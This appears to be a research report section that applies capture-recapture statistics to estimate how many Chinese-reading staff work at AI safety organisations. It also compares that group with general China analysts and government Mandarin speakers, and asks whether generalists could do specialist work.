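The Lincoln–Petersen method estimates the total number of Chinese readers from the overlap between two lists. In an invented example, staff pages identify 40 readers and publications identify 30, with 15 names on both lists. Half of the people on the publication list are also on the staff-page list, so the staff-page list presumably contains half of all readers, and the total is 40 × 30 / 15 = 80. The lists name 55 different people, so both missed the other 25.

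The estimate tends to be too high for small groups because $m$ is in the denominator. If chance had produced 10 matches instead of 15, the estimate would have risen by 40, but 20 matches would have lowered it by only 20. The statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction in 1951:

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{16} - 1 \approx 78$$

The standard error, or how far chance alone typically moves the estimate, is about 10, so a rough 95 percent interval runs from 58 to 99. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (Zult, van der Heijden and Bakker, 2023) simulated a population of 100 in which one list included half the people and the other included a fifth. Over 20,000 runs, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate averaged 105.3 and Chapman's averaged 100.1.

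The same formula can be used to check a publication search. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) searched a sample of 2,000 for a certain kind of market, once by keyword and once by meaning. The keyword search found 49 and the search by meaning found 56, with 30 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 91, so the two searches together probably missed about 16. The paper uses this estimate to test the searches and not as a reliable total, because both were likely to miss the same markets.

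The method assumes nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists. AI safety staff change jobs often, so both lists should date from the same few months. The method also assumes the researcher can recognize the same person on both lists, which is harder with Chinese names. Two people called Wei Zhang could be mistaken for one person, which would lower the estimate. Someone who publishes under a pinyin name but uses an English first name at work could be mistaken for two people, which would raise it.

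### Lists from the same social circle

The assumption of independence is the most likely to fail. Suppose both lists in the invented example come from a circle of 80 Chinese readers who go to the same conferences and write papers together, and that another 80 have no contact with it. The lists would still contain 40 and 30 names with about 15 in common, and the formula would still give 80, half the true number of 160. Milder dependence also lowers the estimate, because people who are easy to find turn up on both lists. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes a similar problem. The hospital doctors who code diagnoses for the national database often also report cases to the other registers, so a case in one is more likely to be in another.

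Very small overlaps cause a different problem. The table uses the same invented lists of 40 and 30 names and varies only how many names they share.

| Names in common | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman | Standard error (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 78 | 10 |
| 5 | 240 | 211 | 66 |
| 2 | 600 | 423 | 194 |
| 0 | infinite | 1,270 | 873 |

If the two lists share two names, finding a third would cut the Lincoln–Petersen estimate from 600 to 400. Chapman's correction helps less when the overlap is this small. When Zult and colleagues had each list catch only 15 percent of a population of 100, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate averaged 146 and Chapman's 92.

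Xu, Fyfe and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada*, used the method on people who have strong reasons to avoid being counted. They used two surveys that recruited through a needle exchange, shelters and posters, and identified participants by a code made from their initials, gender and date of birth. The surveys reached 254 people in 2003 and 250 in 2005, with 19 in both. The estimate was 3,329, with a 95 percent interval of 2,246 to 5,078, well above the accepted figure of 1,500 to 2,000. If another 13 people had taken part in both surveys but given different details the second time, the corrected estimate would be about 2,000, though Xu and colleagues thought such errors rare. They also note that no estimate of this kind includes people who had no chance of taking part.

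Nguyen, De and colleagues (2022) show the effect of overlap even more clearly in *Estimated population size of the people who inject drugs in Thai Nguyen*. They ran two rounds of recruitment in each of two Vietnamese districts, with 130 people per round. In one district, 79 people took part in both rounds, and the simple estimate was 214. In the other, 12 did, and the estimate was 1,408. After adjusting for how participants had recruited each other, the 95 percent intervals were 196 to 268 and 1,120 to 4,452.

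With a third list, an estimate can allow for some dependence between lists. Dulce Rubio and colleagues used three lists to estimate deaths in Gaza between 7 October 2023 and 30 June 2024. Their method lets any two lists overlap more than by chance, but assumes no further interaction among all three. They estimated 59,441 deaths (interval 50,708 to 68,173), about 26 percent more than the official figure. For a count of people who read Chinese, the third list could be survey respondents or former fellows, although these may well come from the same circle too.

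Drawing one list at random deals with the problem more directly, because random selection makes that list independent of the other, however unrepresentative the other is. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) estimated breast cancer recurrences in Atlanta by combining hospital reports with a review of medical records for a random sample of 200 patients.

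For AI safety organizations, a researcher could pick one in five people from all the team pages and ask each privately whether they read Chinese. Suppose 40 Chinese readers on those pages are already known, and the sample includes 12 readers, of whom 4 are new. Each new reader represents five people, so the estimate is about 20 unknown readers and 60 in total, with a standard error of about 9. The researcher would have to persuade nearly everyone in the sample to answer, but inside the middle boundary that means about 200 people instead of 988. The estimate would still miss contractors and others who aren't on a team page.

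Chapman's formula estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two lists, and the staff-page count contains two lists that can be used this way. The Oxford Martin initiative's China sub-group has seven probable members, and the other groups have 23 people under the loose rule, including two in Beijing. Four people are on both lists. The formula gives about 37 people, 11 more than the 26 already named, with a standard error of 8.5. The true number is probably higher because these groups recruit from one another and company staff had almost no chance of being on either list.

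## How many general China analysts there are, and how the two groups compare

AI safety organizations outside mainland China list 11 to 24 people on their public staff pages who work mainly on China, and the true number is probably somewhat higher. Many more people study China for a living without working on AI risk. Schneider and Prasad put their number at about 700 in 2022, in a forum post on the risk of war between the United States and China. If some of these people could do the same job as the specialists, the shortage of specialists would matter less.

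### Where the 700 comes from

Schneider, the lead author, hosts the ChinaTalk podcast. Over five years he had interviewed more than 250 China-focused journalists, academics and policymakers for it, and he drew on those conversations, his own work in think tanks and his reading. He and Prasad did not count people by name. They warn that some of their numbers could be off by a factor of two, and they describe the American groups twice, with different results:

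| People studying China in the United States, outside government agencies | First description | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Washington think tanks | 24 fellows | 15 senior fellows and 24 assistants |
| Federally funded research centres, such as RAND | not mentioned | 50 |
| Military colleges and universities | 24 | 100 |
| Academics whose work touches on policy | 250 | 250 |
| **Subtotal** | **298** | **439** |
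| Private sector | "a few dozen", taken here as 36 | 100 |
| **Total** | **334** | **539** |

Schneider and Prasad give two figures for military institutions, first two dozen and then, within two paragraphs, a hundred. They don't explain the difference, but the first figure may cover only the staff colleges that train serving officers.

Neither version reaches 700. Schneider and Prasad get to that total by adding academics outside the United States and China whose work influences thinking in Washington. They don't say how many there are, but the gap between 439 and 700 implies about 260. They leave the 100 people in the private sector out of the total because they think that work mostly serves companies rather than the public. Yet the summary at the top of the post describes all 700 as being in the United States.

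The summary's next sentence contains another slip. It refers to "the 600", and a footnote implies the same total by saying that including neighbouring fields would double the number to 1,200. An earlier draft probably had this lower total. When a commenter found an unrelated error in the summary, about the odds of war, Schneider replied that they had written it at the last minute. The post therefore supports an American figure of about 440, or 540 with the private sector.

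Academics make up more than half of the 439, so the total can't be much more reliable than the estimate of 250 academics. Schneider and Prasad scaled that estimate from the Public Intellectuals Program, in which the National Committee on United States-China Relations trains China scholars to make their work more useful to policymakers. The programme takes 20 academics every two years and had run for 15 years, so it had trained about 150. It isn't clear why 150 graduates should mean 250 policy-minded academics rather than 200 or 500. The American subtotal would be 689 if the true number was 500, which is within Schneider and Prasad's margin of error, and 314 if it was 125.

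Schneider and Prasad also compare the number with macroeconomics to argue that the field is neglected. The American Economic Association has 23,000 members. They assume that half are practising academics and that half of those do significant work relevant to the Federal Reserve. That gives nearly 6,000 economists, more than eight times 700, but the definition of a relevant economist is much looser than their definition of a China analyst. They concede in the footnote that a fair comparison might include scholars of international relations and historians of American and East Asian foreign policy. With 1,200 China analysts, the ratio falls to about five.

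### Few of them work on technology

Schneider and Prasad made a rough count of the researchers on the topics that matter most for catastrophic risk:

| Topic | People |
|---|---|
| The Chinese military | 20 |
| Decision-making by the Party leadership | 12 |
| Semiconductor policy | 5 |
| Space | 5 |
| Nuclear policy | 5 |
| Biotechnology | 3 |
| Geoengineering | 1, half-time |

The total is about 50, or 46 if the nuclear specialists are among the 20 who study the military. None of the three biotechnology researchers studied it from the perspective of biological risk. The list doesn't include AI, although Schneider and Prasad wanted funders to commission a study of what people in China were saying about AI safety. CSET, which they praise at length, had more than 30 analysts and had translated over 100 Chinese policy documents by then, so some people were certainly studying Chinese AI.

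They also estimated that think tanks and similar employers, such as the consultancy Eurasia Group, had only 25 full-time openings a year for people under 26. This is hard to reconcile with two dozen assistants at the leading think tanks unless many of the openings were elsewhere or the jobs lasted only about a year. A think-tank veteran who sent Schneider comments said that early-career posts often have a fixed term, so even successful applicants immediately have to start looking for the next one. Schneider and Prasad thought that $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field. If that means 25 extra posts a year, each would cost $200,000.

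### Other counts of China analysts

Keller and colleagues' list of 2,200 experts on Chinese politics is better evidence because it names actual people. At most about 730 of them are in the United States, which is close to Schneider and Prasad's published total but well above the 440 supported by the figures that make up that total. If two thirds of the Americans are academics, as on the whole list, there are up to 490 American academics, roughly twice Schneider and Prasad's 250.

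Both figures could be right, because Keller and colleagues did not limit their list to academics who write about policy, but did leave out specialists on other subjects, such as Chinese biotechnology, unless somebody also considered them experts on politics. Asking people to name experts also favours well-known people, so it probably misses many of the research assistants whom Schneider and Prasad counted.

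A wider definition can give much larger numbers. McCourt, in *Knowing the PRC*, thinks the number of credentialed China experts has grown from a handful of former diplomats, businesspeople, missionaries' children and scholars in the 1970s to "many thousands". He includes people in government, Wall Street analysts and media commentators. Some of these people, such as investment analysts who follow Chinese property developers, would be of little use to an AI safety organization.

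Surveys of the profession don't provide a total either. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about their attitudes to China. Their work involved having views on China policy, but many of them may not study China, so the number surveyed can't be treated as a minimum for the number of China analysts.

For the United States, a range of roughly 300 to 750 China analysts outside government seems reasonable. The lower end assumes that Schneider and Prasad overestimated the number of academics by a factor of two, and the upper end comes from Keller and colleagues. A fifth of the people on the worldwide Keller list are in mainland China, which leaves about 1,760 elsewhere.

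### Officials who speak Mandarin

These counts exclude the many China analysts who work for governments. In Britain, the website Parallel Parliament republishes ministers' answers to repeated questions about how many Foreign Office staff speak Mandarin. In January 2022, 63 staff had passed an exam at C1 or C2, the two highest CEFR levels, within the previous five years (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2022). That December, 64 had valid passes, 23 of them at C2, according to Parallel Parliament. The number was again 64 in March 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *China*, 2025).

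A November 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament gives almost 75 valid passes, but some staff may hold one at each level. If 23 people held both, as many as had C2 in 2022, the passes would belong to only about 52 people. The number of people with passes could therefore have fallen even though the reported figure rose.

Steerpike, the Spectator magazine's gossip columnist, obtained a much lower figure through a freedom of information request: 22 diplomats with a C1 pass in Mandarin, down from 45 in 2016. The request may have covered a narrower group of staff than the ministers' answers did, but the published figures don't make this clear.

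All these numbers leave out people who read Chinese well but never took the exam. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2025), the minister acknowledged that exam passes miss native speakers and people with other qualifications. The Foreign Office has no full central record of its staff's languages and considers one too expensive to compile. Passes also expire after five years, so a diplomat who learned Mandarin in 2015 and still uses it may not be counted. The December 2022 figure excludes staff hired locally at embassies, who in Beijing presumably include many native speakers.

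Australia has a similar count. Its foreign ministry had 47 diplomats with a current professional-level test result in Mandarin or Cantonese, about 1.2 percent of the total, according to the Lowy Institute's *Chinese-Australians in the Australian Public Service*. At the defence ministry, 1.7 percent of civilian staff described themselves as proficient. The data are from August 2020, and the foreign ministry's figure excludes locally engaged staff, according to a note to the institute's *Proficiency in Chinese languages in DFAT and Defence*. The institute compares both percentages with the 3.7 percent of Australians who speak Mandarin or Cantonese at home. That comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because many of those people couldn't pass a professional test.

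Australia's recruitment seems unlikely to raise the number quickly. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *You Can’t Diplomacise What You Don’t Understand*, a recent parliamentary report found that the foreign ministry's graduate programme neither requires an Asian language nor sets a target for recruiting people who speak one. The committee heard two explanations for the decline in language study: that AI would make it unnecessary, and that Australians with Asian backgrounds would fill the gap.

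Those Australians face obstacles in getting security clearances. Better data exist for the United States, where 61 percent of clearance applicants with connections to China were unsuccessful between 2010 and 2019, compared with 34 percent of applicants with connections to other countries, according to the Lowy Institute. People who read Chinese and can't get a clearance may be available to charities and universities instead, though AI policy jobs that require a clearance are closed to them.

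The only figure for the European Union is a guess. China Daily (2016), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that Defraigne, a former EU official, thought no more than 20 of the EU's 55,000 staff spoke fluent Chinese. He was arguing that the EU should train more of them, so he had a reason to emphasize the shortage. National governments aren't much better prepared, according to Stec's *Honing the “China Reflex” that allows European governments to anticipate and respond*. The Mercator Institute confidentially surveyed eleven European governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, and found that most lacked dedicated resources for understanding China. Stec doesn't say how many people they employ for this.

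One British ministry has about 60 people with documented Mandarin, while the staff-page count found three across all AI safety organizations outside mainland China. The true difference is probably much smaller, because staff pages rarely mention that a technical researcher reads Chinese.

### The ratio between the two groups

The table divides three estimates of the number of general China analysts by the two staff-page totals.

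| General China analysts | Number | For each of 11 specialists (strict rule) | For each of 24 specialists (loose rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and Prasad's American groups, without the private sector, 2022 | 439 | 40 | 18 |
| Schneider and Prasad's published total, 2022 | 700 | 64 | 29 |
| Keller and colleagues' list, outside mainland China, 2024 | 1,760 | 160 | 73 |

There are between 18 and 160 general China analysts per specialist, and most of that range comes from differing definitions rather than uncertainty about headcounts. With the 80,000 Hours ceiling of 100 specialists in 2021 instead of the staff-page count, and Schneider and Prasad's figure of 700 general analysts, the ratio would be only seven. That ceiling was probably too high, for the reasons already given.

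The first row compares American analysts with specialists in several countries. If the American specialists are those at Carnegie and IAPS and the two Future of Life Institute fellows whom the count did not place elsewhere, there are 7 to 12 of them, and the ratio within the United States is between 37 and 63. It is higher than in the first row because several of the specialist groups are in Britain, while Schneider and Prasad counted only Americans in detail.

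The analyst figures are also older, from 2022 and 2024, while the specialist figures are mostly from 2026. The specialist group has probably grown faster relative to its size, since nearly half of the people who meet the strict rule work for organizations or programmes that began after 2021. At 25 new posts a year, the general field would have grown by only 100 people between 2022 and 2026, even if nobody had left, not counting academia. The ratio of analysts to specialists was almost certainly higher in 2022 than it is now, though nobody did a staff-page count that year.

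The largest problem is that the two groups overlap. Everyone on the specialist list who is paid to study China is also a China analyst, and 4 of the 11 people who meet the strict rule work at Carnegie, a general foreign policy think tank in Washington. Schneider and Prasad's list of the leading think tanks is left unfinished after five names, so it may have included Carnegie. Adding or removing seven people barely changes a total of 700, but it greatly changes the smaller group. If Carnegie's staff count only as general analysts, 7 to 17 specialists remain, and the ratio rises to between 41 and 100 general analysts per specialist, assuming 700 general analysts.

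It may make more sense to treat the specialists as a subset of China analysts, which would make them about 2 to 3 percent of 700. This evidence isn't enough to calculate a ratio for people who read Chinese, because Schneider and Prasad mention language only for the think tanks, where they say the young assistants have "at least passable Mandarin". That could be well short of the level needed to catch a mistake in a translated regulation.

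### Whether a general analyst can do the specialist's job

A ratio of 30 to 1 matters to AI safety organizations only if general China analysts could help them, and there are some reasons to think they could. Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist then at the University of Michigan, told the US Congress in 2022 that collecting and translating Chinese speeches and directives was tedious, but that the hardest part was having enough context to interpret them. Schneider and Prasad quote her testimony to argue for training more analysts. General China analysts already have this context. Someone who has followed Chinese ministries for ten years can probably judge how seriously to take a document on AI from one of them, even if they have never read a paper on AI safety.

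Expertise in a subject may also be easier to acquire than expertise on China. Schneider and Prasad give two examples from CSET. Saif Khan, a former lawyer with a physics degree, became one of the leading experts on American semiconductor policy in two years. Remco Zwetsloot, who had been working on a doctorate in a loosely related area of political science, did the same in skilled immigration policy. Schneider and Prasad say neither was uniquely talented and credit CSET's generous funding of $55 million over five years. These are hand-picked successes, and neither man began as a China analyst, but they suggest that a capable analyst with time and money can learn a technical policy area in about two years.

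Some people have already moved from China work to AI safety, including a Safe AI Forum researcher who, according to his biography, came from three organizations that specialize in China. Moving from AI to China work may take longer. A former CIA analyst told Schneider that the intelligence agencies' worst problem was having too many people without China expertise working on China, because demand had grown faster than the agencies could hire and train. That is one person's impression, but the agencies have far more money than any AI safety charity.

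The case against substitution is mostly about what general analysts work on and whether they have time for other work. Schneider and Prasad found about 50 people working on the topics they considered most relevant, and only a few of those worked on technology. They also write that academics seldom change subject to suit a policy question, because universities reward publications in established disciplines and researchers who want to write for policymakers have to do it on nights and weekends. The 250 academics are more than half of the American total, so far fewer than 440 people could take on AI work at short notice.

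Government analysts are even less available. A British diplomat with C2 Mandarin can't spend a day a week checking translations for a charity, and what they write about Chinese AI policy may stay inside the Foreign Office. The 64 people with exam passes can help outsiders only if they publish, change jobs or answer outsiders' questions.

Career pressure may also make general analysts less suitable for some of the work. Many of the people Cerny and Truex questioned perceived "hawkflation", or groupthink, in Washington's discussion of China. An analyst who fears seeming soft on Beijing may be reluctant to argue for sharing safety research with Chinese laboratories. But Cerny and Truex also found a noticeable diversity of opinion rather than a rigid consensus, so an organization that wants someone to work on cooperation shouldn't have much trouble finding a China analyst who favours it.

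How well substitution works also depends on the task. A general analyst should do well at explaining which body issued a rule, whether its wording signals a change of policy, and whom to ask about it. But an analyst who doesn't know why deception by AI systems worries safety researchers may overlook the removal of references to it from a draft standard on generative AI, because the change looks like routine editing. The biotechnology example suggests that people can work on the right technology for years without asking the question an AI safety organization cares about.

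For many purposes, a few hours of a general analyst's time would be enough. If 5 percent of the 700 general analysts spent one day a week on catastrophic AI risk, those 35 people would add 7 full-time equivalents, close to the 7.9 in the strict staff-page count. The 5 percent is invented, but the calculation shows that a small shift in what general analysts work on could nearly match everything the specialists do now. Nobody should assume that this shift has already happened, because it would make the field nearly twice as large as the staff pages suggest.

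Some European governments get access to general analysts without employing them. The Dutch foreign ministry coordinates the China Knowledge Network, which links at least eight institutions and helps guide national research on China, according to Stec. The French foreign ministry exchanges staff with the Mercator Institute. AI safety organizations could probably set up something similar for less than it would cost them to each hire a specialist. But Stec doesn't think networks are a complete replacement, and he recommends that governments also develop their own specialists for high-stakes areas, including AI.

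### Whether more analysis would reduce the risk

All this assumes that better analysis of China reduces catastrophic risk, whoever provides it. Schneider and Prasad argue from history. They suggest, for example, that if Washington had understood the divisions between Japan's army and navy, it might have designed export controls that did not provoke the attack on Pearl Harbor. They also give odds for each step of the argument:

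- Western philanthropic funding for research can influence global policy towards China: 80 to 90 percent.
- More funding can improve the current research: 75 to 90 percent.
- The way the world deals with China could materially reduce the risk: 40 to 60 percent.

If each of these estimates is conditional on the ones before it, they multiply to between 24 and 49 percent. Schneider and Prasad call the numbers hunches.

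The longtime CIA analyst who doubted that lack of understanding is a major cause of war risk would put the odds far lower. On this view, Washington might still have cut off Japan's oil in 1941 even if it had been better informed.

Better analysis would be cheap compared with the defence budget. CSET received $55 million, so the analyst must have been exaggerating in guessing that another CSET would cost about as much as one training flight for a fighter jet. The analyst also agreed with Schneider that outsiders can compete with the intelligence agencies on large strategic questions. These are usually "mysteries", which nobody, including Xi Jinping, can answer, rather than "secrets", which somebody knows and is hiding. The agencies have a clear advantage on military capabilities, where much of the information is secret.

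Whether Beijing would keep an agreement to limit dangerous AI systems is largely a mystery in this sense, so public analysts should be able to study it about as well as the CIA can. The AI systems a Chinese military laboratory is training are a secret, and AI safety organizations are unlikely to uncover it however many Chinese readers they have.

The analyst's scepticism applies less to factual errors that officials have no stake in keeping. In one case that Schneider and Prasad describe, senior American defence officials had been saying in speeches that China spent about a hundred times as much on AI as it probably did, and CSET's research on Chinese budgets helped to correct them. It is unknown whether that changed any policy, but the correction required people who could find and read Chinese budget documents. CSET employed them to study technology rather than catastrophic risk.
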